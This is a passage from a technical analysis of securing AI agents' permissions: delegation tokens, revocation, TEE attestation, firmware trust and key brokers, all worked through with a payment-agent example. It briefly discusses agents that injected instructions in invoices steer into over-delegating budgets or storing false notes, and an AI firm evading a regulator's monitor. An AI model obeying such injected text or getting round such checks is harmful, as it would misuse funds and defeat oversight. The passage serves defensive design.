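The depth falls at every handover, so every chain must end. To check a child token, the gateway works back from it to the token that the policy engine signed. At each step it checks that the signature is valid, that nobody has revoked the token, and that the limits follow the rule.

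The rule is stricter than a macaroon's in one respect, because the resource must stay the same. An agent with a token for "payments to A and B" cannot give its helper a token for B alone. To allow this, the company would have to define payments to A and payments to B as separate resources from the start.

A bigger problem appears when a parent has more than one child. Suppose a parent has a budget of 10 calls and gives two children 10 each. Both children satisfy the rule, since 10 ≤ 10, because the gateway compares each child with a record of the parent's limits at the time of delegation, not with the other child. The three agents can then make 30 calls in total if the gateway counts the calls on each token separately, but only 10 if it also subtracts every call from the parent's budget. Suresh and Gao write that the gateway checks the remaining budget, but they give no rule for the total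 across several children.

With separate counting, the excess would grow quickly. If every agent passed its full budget of 10 calls to two others, down to the sample policy's maximum depth of three, there would be 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 tokens and 150 calls. The sample banking token allows only one call and expires after 30 seconds, which keeps the numbers small in practice. But the budget limits the number of calls, not their value, so even one call could transfer a very large sum unless something else limits the amount.

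One fix is to require that the children's budgets plus whatever the parent keeps total no more than the parent's original budget. However, a gateway that sees only one child's token cannot check this, so an agent influenced by an injected instruction could give the full budget to each of ten helpers, each with a token that looks correct. Enforcing the limit requires a shared record. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that keeps such a record for the estimated cost of risky actions. The system reserves the cost in a common ledger before it issues a token, and it makes each reservation in a single indivisible step so that two agents acting at once cannot both spend the same remaining amount. Its tokens also contain a hash of the data behind the decision and stop working if that data changes, so a token for paying B's invoice could lapse once the finance clerk had paid it.

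### Chained tokens for agents from different companies

AgentCap assumes one policy engine and one gateway. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, consider agents and services from different organizations. Their paper is a proposal from Accenture Labs and reports no measurements.

In the proposal's example, a traveller planning a trip to Paris signs a token that gives a coordinating agent, Atlas, a budget of $5,000. Atlas then signs a token that allows a flight agent, Skyway, to reserve tickets for up to $1,500, and links this token to its own. The airline's booking service follows the links back to the traveller, checking each signature and checking that no agent has passed on more authority than it received. It can also confirm that Skyway is the agent the token was meant for by sending it a random string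 to sign. The proposal leaves this last check to the service, and a service that skips it is treating the token as a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use.

At first the agents may only make reservations. Once the traveller approves the whole plan, Atlas revokes the first tokens and issues new ones that let the agents spend money.

Checking that each token is narrower than the last can be difficult. Suppose Atlas may book economy flights for up to 5,000 dollars and gives Skyway a token for any flight up to 1,500 dollars. Skyway's token has a lower spending limit but also covers business class, so it is not narrower. Subramanian and Sengupta note that the test for narrowness depends on the field of use. Macaroons avoid the comparison because every new restriction applies in addition to the old ones.

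Enforcing a shared total is harder here. Atlas also delegates to agents that book hotels, restaurants and local transport. If it gave each of the four agents a budget of 5,000 dollars, every token would pass the check, and the airline has no reason to know what the hotel has charged. The proposal does not describe a running total shared by all the services.

Subramanian and Sengupta's paper gives more attention than AgentCap to keeping secrets away from the language model. A separate program, the wallet, holds the private keys and sends proofs directly to the service, while the agent learns only whether they succeeded. Subramanian and Sengupta want every refusal from the wallet to look the same, so that an attacker cannot learn the rules by trying different requests. AgentCap tells the agent why a request was refused, which helps it find a permitted way to finish the task but could help an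 attacker in the same way.

### How long a stolen token works

Suppose a thief copies the payment agent's bearer token at 9:00 on Monday, and the company notices and reports the theft at 14:00. How long the thief can use the token depends on how the bank learns that it is no longer valid.

| Method | In the example, the token works until | In general |
|---|---|---|
| The original Friday expiry, with nothing else | the end of Friday | the rest of its lifetime |
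| Expiry five minutes after issue | 9:05 at the latest | at most one lifetime, even if nobody notices |
| A list of revoked tokens that the bank downloads every hour | 15:00 at the latest | time to notice, plus up to one download interval |
| An online check for every order | 14:00 | time to notice |

Short expiry is the only method here that works when nobody notices the theft. But the agent has to keep obtaining new tokens, and payments stop if the issuer is unavailable. Short expiry also doesn't stop a thief who can keep reading the server's memory, because they will copy each new token.

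The other methods need information from outside the token. Subramanian and Sengupta write that revocation is extremely hard or even impossible if the service checks tokens entirely offline. They consider the delay of an online check acceptable in most cases, because agents are usually connected. According to Biscuit's documentation, other software must provide revocation, but each block has its own identifier, which makes revocation lists fairly precise. The bank can block the first block's identifier to reject every token derived from it, or a later block's identifier to reject only that branch. Even tokens with the same contents have different identifiers, according to Biscuit's library reference, so the company can revoke one helper's token without affecting another helper with the same permission. Two macaroons that add the same restrictions to the same original are identical, so the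 company would have to add something like a serial number to tell them apart.

Some designs combine these methods. The agent's macaroon could last until Friday but require a discharge, valid for one minute, from a revocation service. After the company reports the theft, the token stops working within a minute, and the bank doesn't have to contact anyone. Subramanian and Sengupta also suggest a cryptographic accumulator, a short published value that stands for the whole set of valid tokens. Each token includes a proof that it belongs to the set. The bank doesn't have to download a long list, but after the issuer removes a stolen token from the set, the token still works until the bank fetches the new value.

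Most of these methods depend on how soon somebody notices, and software can help with that. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8 and falls by 30 percent after every refused or abnormal call. The system revokes all the agent's permissions when the score drops below 0.3, and three such calls in a row bring it to 0.274. A thief who stays within the limits would not trigger this. An attacker who only wanted to stop the company's payments could trigger it on purpose, by sending invoices that lead the agent into three refused calls.

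Even five minutes is a long time for payments, because a program can spend the full 500 euros with the two suppliers in seconds. The spending limit therefore does more than any of these methods to contain the loss. Revocation matters more for permissions that a thief can exploit gradually, such as access to the company's email.

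## What an execution measurement records

Proof of possession makes the payment agent's token usable only with a private key, but the bank still has to find out which program controls that key. It learns this from the measurement, which under premise 2 must cover the parts that enforce the permissions. What the measurement covers depends on what the machine hashed and when.

### How one value covers many components

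A server loads many components in turn, while its security hardware has only a few registers for recording them. Each register therefore combines many hashes. It starts at a known value, usually zero, and changes only by the rule

new value = H(old value || H(component)),

where H is a hash function and || joins two strings end to end. Engineers call this extending the register. Software cannot set the register to a value of its choice, and normally only a restart returns it to its starting value.

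Suppose the payment agent's server loads firmware F, then an operating-system kernel K, then the agent program A. From the starting value r0, the register goes through

r1 = H(r0 || H(F)),
r2 = H(r1 || H(K)),
r3 = H(r2 || H(A)).

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses small numbers instead: H(F) = 17, H(K) = 42 and H(A) = 58. It replaces the outer hash with a calculation that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the component's number and keeps the last two digits.

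| What the server loads, in order | r1 | r2 | r3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware 17, kernel 42, agent 58 | 17 | 61 | 85 |
| The same, with a changed agent program (59) | 17 | 61 | 86 |
| The same, with a changed kernel (43) | 17 | 62 | 92 |
| Firmware 17, agent 58, kernel 42 | 17 | 77 | 81 |

Any change alters the final value, even loading the same three components in a different order. But the toy rule isn't secure, because someone who installed the changed kernel could get back to 85 by also loading an agent program with the number 51. With a real hash function, nobody can feasibly find such a program.

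The final value doesn't show which component changed, so machines also keep a log of what they loaded. The verifier applies the same rule to the log and checks whether the result matches the signed value. The log needs no special protection, because an edited log would produce a different value.

A component must not measure itself, since a modified agent program could report the hash of the original. Birkholz and colleagues describe a chain in which each layer measures the next one before starting it. Read-only start-up code measures the bootloader, which then measures and loads the kernel. A malicious kernel could report false hashes for everything it loads afterwards, but it can't erase its own hash from the register. The verifier can therefore trust the hashes a kernel reported only if it recognizes the kernel's own hash.

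### Values fixed at launch and values added later

Some hardware measures a protected virtual machine once, when it starts, and never changes that measurement. Software can extend other registers while it runs.

| Technology | Fixed at launch | Extended later |
|---|---|---|
| TPM, a separate security chip | Nothing | Platform Configuration Registers, for firmware, bootloader, kernel and possibly later files |
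| AMD SEV-SNP | Launch measurement of the virtual machine's first memory contents | No registers of its own, though software can add a virtual TPM |
| Intel TDX | A launch digest, MRTD | Four run-time registers, RTMRs |
| Arm CCA | Realm Initial Measurement | Four Realm Extensible Measurements |
| Confidential GPU, such as Nvidia's H100 | Firmware and driver versions, and whether memory protection is on | Nothing about the AI model it runs |

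*Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture Reference Attestation Token* (Frost, Fossati and Mandyam, 2026), an Internet-Draft whose March version expired in September, describes where the measurements come from in Arm's protected virtual machines, which Arm calls realms. Arm's firmware takes the initial measurement before the realm becomes active. Software inside the realm supplies the extensible measurements, so they show only what that software reported. The bank has a reason to believe them if the initial measurement identifies software that reports accurately.

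A launch measurement usually covers the firmware, the kernel and a small start-up file system, but nothing that the server reads from a disk afterwards. *KRAB*, an open scheme for grading confidential-computing systems, calls this the measurement gap and describes two fixes. The company can pack the whole program into the start-up file system, which makes the image large. Or it can use dm-verity, a Linux function that arranges the hashes of all disk blocks in a tree. The measured start-up files contain the tree's top hash, and the kernel checks each block against the tree as it reads it, so changing a limit stored on the disk would cause a read error.

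An operator can also add settings after launch. *KRAB* cites an audit of the TEE behind WhatsApp's Private Processing, in which the security firm Trail of Bits found that the operator could inject environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. One of these, LD_PRELOAD, makes a program load extra code, so an agent program with the right hash could still run code that was never measured. *KRAB* requires software to measure such inputs, authenticate them or treat them as hostile.

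Large models run mostly on GPUs, which produce their own evidence. Genuine reports from the processor and a GPU don't show that the two are connected. The operator could present a GPU report from one server while the agent sends its data to an unprotected GPU in another. *KRAB* requires the protected virtual machine to obtain the GPU's report, verify it and include the report's hash in the evidence that the processor signs.

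*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) uses a shared nonce instead. The GPU's nonce must be derived by a fixed calculation from the same inputs as the processor's, so the verifier can recompute it and reject a report made for another session. A server with eight GPUs needs eight reports, and the whole server fails attestation if any of them fails. Spina and colleagues offer this part only as guidance because GPU attestation still differs between vendors.

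### One attestation, from challenge to decision

Suppose the agent wants to place an order at 10:00. The evidence from its server contains the verifier's nonce, a register value of 85, firmware version 12 and a statement that debugging is off. To judge it, the verifier needs information from three parties, each with a role in Birkholz and colleagues' architecture. The chip's manufacturer, as endorser, vouches for the key that signed the evidence, so relying on the signature requires trust in the hardware. The builder of the approved software, as reference value provider, supplies the number 85. The verifier's owner writes the appraisal policy, which might require the right nonce, a register value of exactly 85, firmware version 11 or later and no debugging.

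If the evidence passes, the verifier signs an attestation result, such as "approved payment agent, release 4", and the bank applies its own policy to that result.

The bank can get the verifier's result in two ways. In the background-check model, the agent sends its evidence to the bank, which forwards it to the verifier and gets the result back. In the passport model, the agent gets the result from the verifier and shows it to the bank. The agent can show the same result to several banks, and the banks never see the detailed evidence. But the result gets older as the agent reuses it, so each bank has to decide how old a result it will accept.

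A positive result can mean less than the bank assumes. *Move fast, make shit*, a post by the Google confidential-computing engineer who blogs as deeglaze, compares several commercial verification services. When the post appeared, Intel's service confirmed that evidence came from genuine TDX hardware with acceptable firmware but did not check the software measurements. Microsoft's service passed on the measurements Microsoft considered important and left the relying party to compare them with reference values. If the bank omitted that comparison, it would accept any program in a genuine TEE, including one that an attacker wrote, so premise 2 would be unsupported even though premise 1 was true.

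### Where the reference value comes from

The number 85 helps the bank only if someone can match it to software that has been examined. The company could publish its source code, and the bank could compile it and compare hashes. But compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files, because compilers may insert dates or folder names, and different compiler versions produce different code. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who follows the build instructions gets the same bytes and the same hash.

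Rebuilding software to check its measurement is feasible for a small agent program and much harder for the layers below it. Cloud providers usually supply the firmware in a customer's virtual machine. According to deeglaze, Google builds its firmware with an internal compiler that is newer than any in a public Linux distribution, so an outsider can't easily repeat the build. Amazon publishes firmware that outsiders can rebuild, but deeglaze considers it poorly maintained. Deeglaze estimates that letting customers bring their own firmware would cost at least 20 million dollars to set up. Microsoft tried this but dropped the trial because too few customers wanted to do the work. Even identical software can produce different launch measurements if two providers place it at different memory addresses.

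*KRAB* grades this problem along with three others:

| Letter | What it grades | Lowest grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Attestation | A0: no usable chain of measurements | A3: direct evidence from the chip, without the cloud provider's software in between |
| R | Reproducibility | R0: no source code or build instructions | R4: anyone can rebuild the identical file |
| B | Binding to a session | B0: the evidence belongs to no particular connection | B2: the evidence contains fresh data from this connection, and the verifier checks it |
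| K | Release of keys | K0: ordinary credentials are enough | K4: the service checks the exact measurement and the connection |

The R grade has four parts, for firmware, operating system, libraries and application. The payment agent might score R4 for its own program and R0 for the provider's firmware. The scheme gives no overall score because a high grade in one column can't make up for a zero in another. With R4 and B0, for example, the bank could identify the approved program but wouldn't know whether it was communicating with that program.

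If the bank can't rebuild the software, it can trust the company to sign it and accept any build with a valid signature. *KRAB* grades this policy K1, whereas a service at K3 requires an exact measurement. With signatures, the company can release a new version without sending every bank a new reference value. deeglaze doubts that many people will write any other kind of policy.

The bank can no longer distinguish one signed build from another. Suppose the company has signed three builds: release 4, a buggy release 3 that skips the limit check, and a test build with no limits that was meant for a mock bank. Under K1, all three pass, so a malicious operator could start the test build and connect it to the real bank. A thief with the signing key could sign a new program, and it would pass too. *KRAB* gives K1 no credit for reproducibility because the bank never uses the exact hash that a reproducible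 build provides.

Some of this loss is avoidable. Requiring a minimum version number excludes release 3, and signing test builds with a separate key excludes the test build. Requiring several independent signers makes a stolen key less useful. deeglaze suggests publishing signed programs at least two weeks before their release, which would give researchers time to spot a hidden change. For the payment agent, the bank could require an exact measurement of the small program that applies the limits and accept signatures for the rest, which changes more often and has less control over the money.

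The company's own staff may be a threat too. Under Spina and colleagues' framework, the platform vendor sets the reference values for the kernel and monitoring software, and the company can't override them. An administrator at the company could then approve a new agent program but not a kernel that hides what the program does.

### What each part of the agent leaves in the record

Spina and colleagues wrote their framework for MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, together with two security vendors. It is a public review draft that sets requirements but reports no tests of them. It divides evidence into three layers: the platform (whether the TEE and its firmware are genuine), the image (which software the machine loaded) and the run-time state (whether the software still behaves as expected). Seven controls for AI belong to the image and run-time layers.

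The following table applies these ideas to the parts of an AI workload. The draft doesn't cover every row, and the frequencies are rough.

| Part | What the machine can record | When | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | An integrity check during decryption, or a signature over the list of model files | On loading | Every few weeks or months |
| Adapters, small sets of extra weights for one task | A hash of each file | On loading, possibly during a run | For each customer or task |
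| System prompt, the operator's standing instructions | A hash of the file | On loading | Every few days or weeks |
| Surrounding program | A hash of the software image | At launch | With each release |
| Tool descriptions | A hash of the list | At launch if the list is fixed | Whenever a tool's provider edits them |
| Memory | A hash of the current contents | After each change | With each invoice |
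| User input | A hash with no reference value | On arrival | With each request |

Weights rarely change, but the files can exceed 100 gigabytes. Spina and colleagues consider it too slow to hash them at start-up, as Linux does with programs. They use authenticated encryption instead, in which decryption fails if anyone has altered the file. The server has to decrypt the weights anyway, so the check adds little time. The draft calls the assurance equivalent to a hash, which is true only if the key and the encrypted file are specific to one model. Otherwise, an older model encrypted under the same key would also decrypt correctly. It is therefore important to record the resulting digest as evidence, as the draft recommends, so that the verifier can identify the model.

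Many agents send their prompts to an AI company's servers instead of loading a model themselves. The agent's measurement then covers the program that sends the prompt but not the weights that produce the answer. To cover the weights, the AI company would have to attest its own servers. An adapter can cause a similar gap within one server, because this small added file changes how the model responds without changing the hash of the main weights.

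Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, suggest fixing the set of tools when the agent starts and including it in the first measurement. The bank could then see that the agent had only these tools. Kurtz and Krawiecka call the idea speculative, and it doesn't work for agents that find new tools as they go. They also note that tools may be harmless separately but dangerous together, such as one that reads files and one that sends email. If a tool runs on another company's server, its provider could change the code without changing the description that the model reads to learn what the tool does.

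Spina and colleagues require a signed list of approved sources for the documents an agent looks up, and a run-time check on connections to any other source. These controls verify where a document came from but not its contents, so a forged invoice in an approved mailbox would pass.

### Premise 2 in three cases

Suppose the machine measures the Python interpreter, which reads programs as text and runs them, but the script that compares each order with the 500-euro limit is on an ordinary disk. If somebody deletes the comparison, the interpreter's hash stays the same and the attestation still succeeds, although nothing enforces the limit any more, so premise 2 is false. Spina and colleagues warn that Linux's measurement system may miss scripts that a program loads while running. The company could put the script in the measured image and make the interpreter refuse to run any other script.

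That repair fails if the agent writes its own scripts, for example to total an invoice, because nobody has a reference value for code that didn't exist at launch. Premise 2 can still be true if those scripts run without access to the payment key and a separate, measured program checks the limit.

A hash of the system prompt identifies the text that was measured, which may not be the text the agent later follows. Suppose the machine hashes the prompt file at 8:00 and an administrator edits it at 9:00. If the program read the file once and kept the text in protected memory, the agent still follows the measured prompt. If it rereads the file for each invoice, the agent follows the new text while the evidence contains the old hash. The program could extend a register at every change, and the bank would then see an unknown value at the next attestation, even if the edit only corrected a spelling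 mistake.

However, a prompt can't reliably enforce a limit, because the model may ignore it. If a measured program or the bank enforces the 500-euro limit, premise 2 still holds after the edit. The edit might still make the agent pay a supplier too early or pay the wrong invoice, but the permission allows those payments, so they fall under premise 5.

The agent's memory is the hardest case because it changes after every invoice, when the agent adds a note such as "paid 400 euros to A". No reference value can therefore exist in advance. The measured program could sign each new version, which would expose changes by the cloud provider, but it would also sign a false note that the agent copied from a malicious invoice, such as "A now uses account C".

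More seriously, the program may use the note about the 400 euros to enforce the limit. If it calculates how much of the 500 euros remains from its stored notes, the provider could restore yesterday's copy of them, with its valid signature, and the agent could spend the money again even though every measured component was correct. The company can prevent this by keeping the running total at the bank, or by including in each signed version a number from a counter that can't go backwards. Otherwise the measurement covers the rule but not the running total the program applies it to, and premise 2 is false.

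### Between the measurement and the payment

If a program hashes a file on the provider's disk and then reads it again to run it, the second read could return different contents from those it hashed. To be safe, the program has to copy the file into protected memory, then hash and run that copy. dm-verity avoids the problem by checking every block as the kernel reads it.

The longer gap comes after loading. Suppose the agent program starts at 8:00 and an attacker takes control of it through a bug at 9:00. When the bank sends a nonce at 10:00, the hardware signs it together with the values from 8:00. Those values are still an accurate record of what the machine loaded, but they don't show the attack. Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces evidence, so a verifier can only decide how much delay to tolerate.

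Spina and colleagues try to shorten the delay by repeating the run-time checks, by default every 60 seconds. Software inside the TEE hashes important kernel tables, lists the loaded kernel modules, and compares new processes and network connections with an approved list. A change just after one check could go unnoticed for almost a minute. If the server stops reporting, it keeps its trusted status for up to two intervals, or two minutes, under the recommended limit. Credentials that depend on the checks may last two to three intervals. Unless somebody revokes its credential, a compromised payment agent could therefore keep a valid one for up to three minutes and spend its whole budget in that time.

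Checking more often helps only against changes the checks can detect. According to the draft, some ways of redirecting kernel functions leave the hashed tables untouched, and an attacker who stays within the program's usual pattern of activity triggers no alarm. The draft also excludes attacks that change only data, such as a flag that marks someone as an administrator. An attacker who used a bug to change the limit in memory from 500 to 50,000 would leave the program file, the kernel tables and the network connections unchanged.

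Because software can't undo an extension, the agent's server can also use a register to give up its approved status. deeglaze suggests doing this when a person logs in to a production machine in an emergency. The machine first stops the workload and deletes its credentials, then extends a register with an extra value. Its measurement then matches no reference value, so it can't pass another attestation until it restarts. This safeguard works against a technician who logs in through the normal route, but an attacker who has already taken over the kernel could skip it.

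## Why the hardware's signature is believed, and when it should not be

The bank accepts the register value of 85 because the server's hardware signed it. Anyone can generate a key and sign that number, so accepting premise 1 requires a reason to believe that this key exists only inside a genuine chip whose firmware reports measurements correctly.

### From the report to the manufacturer

Suppose the payment agent runs on an AMD processor with SEV-SNP. The processor has its own signing key, and AMD vouches for that key with certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular holder. The verifier works its way from the report to AMD:

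1. **Report.** The signature must match the processor's public key. The report also contains the chip's identifier and firmware version.
2. **Chip certificate.** AMD states that this public key belongs to this chip at this firmware version, and signs the statement with an intermediate key.
3. **Intermediate certificate.** AMD's root key signs the intermediate key.
4. **Root certificate.** The root key signs itself, which proves nothing, so the verifier compares it with a copy that it obtained from AMD beforehand.

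These certificates are AMD's endorsements, and the verifier has to trust AMD that what they state is true. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) notes that open chip designs such as OpenTitan let outsiders inspect some of the security logic, but little of how a factory makes the chips and installs the keys.

### Firmware versions and the withdrawal of trust

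Firmware is the manufacturer's software inside the chip, and it has bugs. If a bug in version 10 exposed the signing key, installing version 12 would achieve little if the chip kept the same key. AMD therefore calculates the key from a secret in the chip and the firmware version:

signing key = KDF(chip secret, firmware version),

where KDF is a key-derivation function, which works much like a keyed hash. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, lists version numbers for four components in this calculation, but one number is enough for the example. The key for version 10 doesn't reveal the key for version 12. Someone who obtained the chip secret itself could calculate both, and an update would no longer help.

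A report contains several version numbers, partly because a host can try out an update before committing to it. The agent's server might have these:

| Version | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 10 | What was running when the agent's virtual machine started |
| Reported | 10 | What the host chose to report, which determines the signing key |
| Committed | 11 | The oldest version the machine can return to |
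| Current | 12 | What is running now |

The firmware ensures that its version numbers satisfy reported ≤ committed ≤ current. Suppose version 12 fixes a serious bug, and a server is running version 12 but has committed only version 11. The server has the fix, but its operator could still go back to version 11. Powell therefore suggests checking whether the committed version fixes every vulnerability the verifier cares about.

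Checking the version numbers in the report doesn't stop a forger who has the key for version 10, because the forger can write 12 in every field. But AMD's certificate ties the stolen key to version 10, and the forger can't alter the certificate. The verifier should therefore require version 12 in the certificate too, even though this rejects honest hosts that report an older version to make updates easier for their customers. The launch version also matters, because someone may have copied the agent's secrets while version 10 was running.

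To withdraw trust from version 10, the verifier raises the minimum version in its policy. Waiting for the certificates to expire wouldn't work. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), AMD creates each chip certificate on request, valid for seven years from that date. Its service also accepts requests for old versions, so a forger could get a new certificate for version 10.

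Withdrawing trust from a single AMD chip is difficult. AMD publishes a list of revoked certificates, and such lists identify certificates by serial number. But AMD gives every chip certificate the serial number zero, so the list apparently cannot single out one chip. AMD could revoke the intermediate certificate, but that would affect every processor of the same type. To reject one chip whose key has been exposed, a verifier probably has to keep its own list of chip identifiers.

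### A chip maker or a cloud operator at the root

Other hardware has different roots, and the bank may rely on more companies than the one that holds the root key.

| Hardware | Holder of the root key | Who else the bank may rely on |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | AMD | The cloud operator, if the bank uses its verification service |
| Intel TDX | Intel | The cloud operator, if the bank uses its verification service |
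| Nvidia confidential GPU | Nvidia | The maker of the processor that the GPU works with, and Nvidia's own online service if the bank uses it |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Amazon | Nobody, but Amazon also runs the machine |

The bank can check AMD's certificates itself, without involving the cloud operator. If it instead accepts a signed token from the operator's service, it relies on the company that the TEE was supposed to keep out. Spina and colleagues want each piece of evidence labeled with the kind of verification path it took, since one server can use more than one kind. They don't rank the paths, because a customer that already trusts its cloud operator loses little by using the operator's service.

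With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon designs the system that isolates the enclave, runs the server and holds the root key, so a Nitro report is Amazon's statement about its own machine. It protects the bank against a thief or a dishonest administrator at the company that rents the server. Amazon could still forge a report if it wanted to deceive the bank or a court ordered it to, because no other company has to sign the report. To forge an SEV-SNP report, Amazon would need AMD's help, a flaw in the chip or a successful physical attack.

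One advantage of Amazon's root is that a genuine signature usually means the machine is in a guarded Amazon data centre, because that is where Nitro Enclaves normally run. AMD and Intel sell processors to many buyers, so their signatures alone don't show who has the chip. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a second type of signing key that is unique to one cloud provider and firmware version, with a certificate that names the provider. But the certificate doesn't identify the chip, and the provider's processors of the same type and version apparently share the key. If one machine exposed it, the verifier would have to stop trusting all of them.

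### What the manufacturers don't promise

In the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) assumes that nearly all the host's software is malicious, including the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines, and any other virtual machines on the server. AMD trusts only the processor, its security firmware and the protected virtual machine. It treats several threats as out of scope.

The first is denial of service, which a host can always cause by refusing to run a virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* excludes this threat as well. In the payment agent's case, such an attack might delay the payment to supplier A, but it could not let anyone exceed the 500-euro limit.

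Side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing, are a bigger concern because they can expose secrets. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a paper by researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google, who claim that a malicious host can infer sensitive data from a protected virtual machine. Intel says software inside the TEE can prevent this by following its guidance. AMD's response, also titled *TDXRay*, describes the techniques as known and outside SEV-SNP's threat model. AMD's *SNPeek* responds to a similar study by pointing to new protective features in AMD's Zen 5 processors.

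These answers leave much of the work to the company's programmers, who have to make sure the program's pattern of memory use doesn't depend on the agent's private key. That is realistic for a small cryptographic library, but much harder for all the software around a language model.

AMD also treated physical attacks on memory while a virtual machine is running as out of scope, because it considered them very complex and thought they required considerable resources and access to the machine. Research published in 2025 and 2026 showed that someone with physical access can defeat these guarantees on recent Intel and AMD server processors. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that their result also breaks attestation for Nvidia's GPUs.

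### How the manufacturers responded

Intel responded to the first of these papers by saying that such attacks were outside the protection its memory encryption offered. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so a company that tracks risks only through the catalogue could miss this one. Intel did recommend an integrity feature in newer processors that gives additional protection against some of the attacks. When the researchers extended their work to newer hardware, Intel kept the same position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD also said it planned no mitigation, in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

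A manufacturer may still fix a type of flaw that it excludes from its threat model. In December 2025 AMD released firmware updates for a flaw that requires physical access to exploit. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the updates as an additional layer of defence. It also lists a bit in the platform information that presumably lets a verifier check whether a machine has the fix.

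In March 2026 a researcher affiliated with the security firm Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted an important key from an Intel platform. According to Intel (2026), the systems he worked on lacked current mitigations and a recommended write protection. Intel may not be impartial about a flaw in its own product, but its account is a good reason to reject machines with old firmware.

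The manufacturers' position is reasonable for their intended market, where a cloud company guards its buildings and wants to keep its customers. But it means that a verifier also needs information about how well the machine is physically protected, which the signature doesn't contain. Intel acknowledges that relying parties should understand this protection.

### What a verifier can do

Requiring current firmware is the easiest step. Gloria Z argues that a verifier should treat older versions as insecure as soon as a fix is available. The bank would then refuse the agent's payments until the cloud provider had updated its servers. This is inconvenient, but probably worth it for a permission to spend money.

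The verifier also needs to know where the machine is and who holds it. Intel suggests that owners show which platforms they control by identifying the certificates they hold. For AMD processors, a cloud provider could give the bank a list of the identifiers of the chips in its data centre, and the bank could reject any other chip. Someone still has to check that the machines are in the building and that the provider controls access to them. Even then, a thief who had extracted a key from a listed chip could sign reports from anywhere, so the bank has to remove a chip from the list as soon as it has reason to think the chip's key is exposed.

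Finally, the bank can require reports with independent roots of trust. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of defeating one machine. If the bank accepts an order only when two machines have approved it, and the attacker's chances against each are independent, the risk falls to 0.01 percent. But if the same technician can open both machines, the risk may stay close to 1 percent. The bank would therefore want chips from different makers in buildings run by different companies.

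A processor and a GPU in one server don't meet this condition, even though AMD and Nvidia have separate root keys. Researchers quoted by SecurityWeek explain that Nvidia's confidential computing relies on the processor's protected virtual machine, so a successful attack on the processor can undermine both reports.

### The same report from three machines

Suppose an AI firm has promised a regulator that it will run its model only behind a program that refuses certain requests. The regulator receives a report with a valid AMD signature, current firmware, a fresh nonce and a measurement that exactly matches the approved program. How far should the regulator believe the report?

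If the machine belongs to a neutral cloud company, the report is strong evidence. The AI firm's staff can't get to the server, and the cloud company would risk its other customers' trust by helping the firm cheat. Someone could still bribe a technician, however. The regulator should also check that the cloud company is neutral, since the AI firm might be its largest customer.

If the machine is in the firm's own data centre, the report is still good evidence that nobody installed the wrong program by mistake and that no outside hacker replaced the right one, but it is weak evidence that the firm itself isn't cheating. The firm can open the server, practise on spare machines for months and show the regulator only a successful result. Cameras, seals and surprise inspections would help, but the regulator would then be relying on them at least as much as on the signature.

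A hostile state could do everything the firm could, with more money and without admitting inspectors. It might also pressure a chip maker or tamper with the hardware before installation. The regulator should give the hardware's signed report little more weight than the state's own assurance. Gloria Z warns that relying only on chip makers in one country is probably unacceptable for an international agreement.

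The signature is equally valid in all three cases, but it is weaker evidence in the second and third because the chip makers designed attestation for a tenant who doesn't trust the host. The tenant owns the secrets and chooses the software, so AMD's threat model treats the protected virtual machine as trusted. When the AI firm runs its own servers, it is both tenant and host, and the regulator is the outsider who needs protection. The chip then has to keep its signing key secret from its owner, who has unlimited physical access and a motive to extract it.

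Denial of service also becomes more serious. An outage hurts an ordinary tenant, but the AI firm might gain by switching off the program that refuses requests and blaming a power failure. The regulator can make the firm's permission lapse whenever reports stop. This works only if the model needs something that the firm can't get without the permission, such as a key held by someone else that decrypts the weights. A firm with an unencrypted copy of the weights could run the model on another machine without ever requesting a report.

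## Ways to tie a permission to a measured workload

The regulator in the last example could make the AI firm's permission lapse only by holding back something that the model needed. Likewise, the payment agent must need something to pay, such as a secret, a key or an approval, and must be able to get or use it only while running the approved program. Engineers have four main ways to arrange this, and they can combine them.

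The arrangements differ in how they handle four events. In the first, a thief copies the token. In the second, a thief with an ordinary laptop passes on a report from someone else's genuine machine (relaying). In the third, an attacker uses a bug to take over the agent after it has passed the check. In the fourth, the company installs release 5, a routine update that changes the measurement from 85 to 91.

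### A secret released after a check

Suppose the bank already accepts orders from anyone who has a certain secret. The company can move this secret from the agent's server to a key broker, a service that releases secrets only to workloads whose evidence passes appraisal. The messages are as follows:

1. The agent program starts in its TEE without any permission. It generates an encryption key pair and asks the broker for the payment secret.
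2. The broker sends a nonce.
3. The hardware signs a report with the measurement 85, the nonce and a hash of the agent's public key. The agent sends the report and the key to the broker.
4. The verifier appraises the report and sends the broker its result.
5. The broker encrypts the secret with the agent's public key and sends it.
6. The agent decrypts the secret and uses it to send orders to the bank, as any other customer would.

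*Trustworthy Enrollment of Secure Credentials* (Novak, Richardson and Birkholz, 2026) describes this kind of arrangement for services that can't process attestation results. The encryption in step 5 matters because the cloud provider's software may carry the messages. The paper's latest revision treats the program that forwards the request as potentially untrusted and forbids the broker from choosing a secret based on that program's identity.

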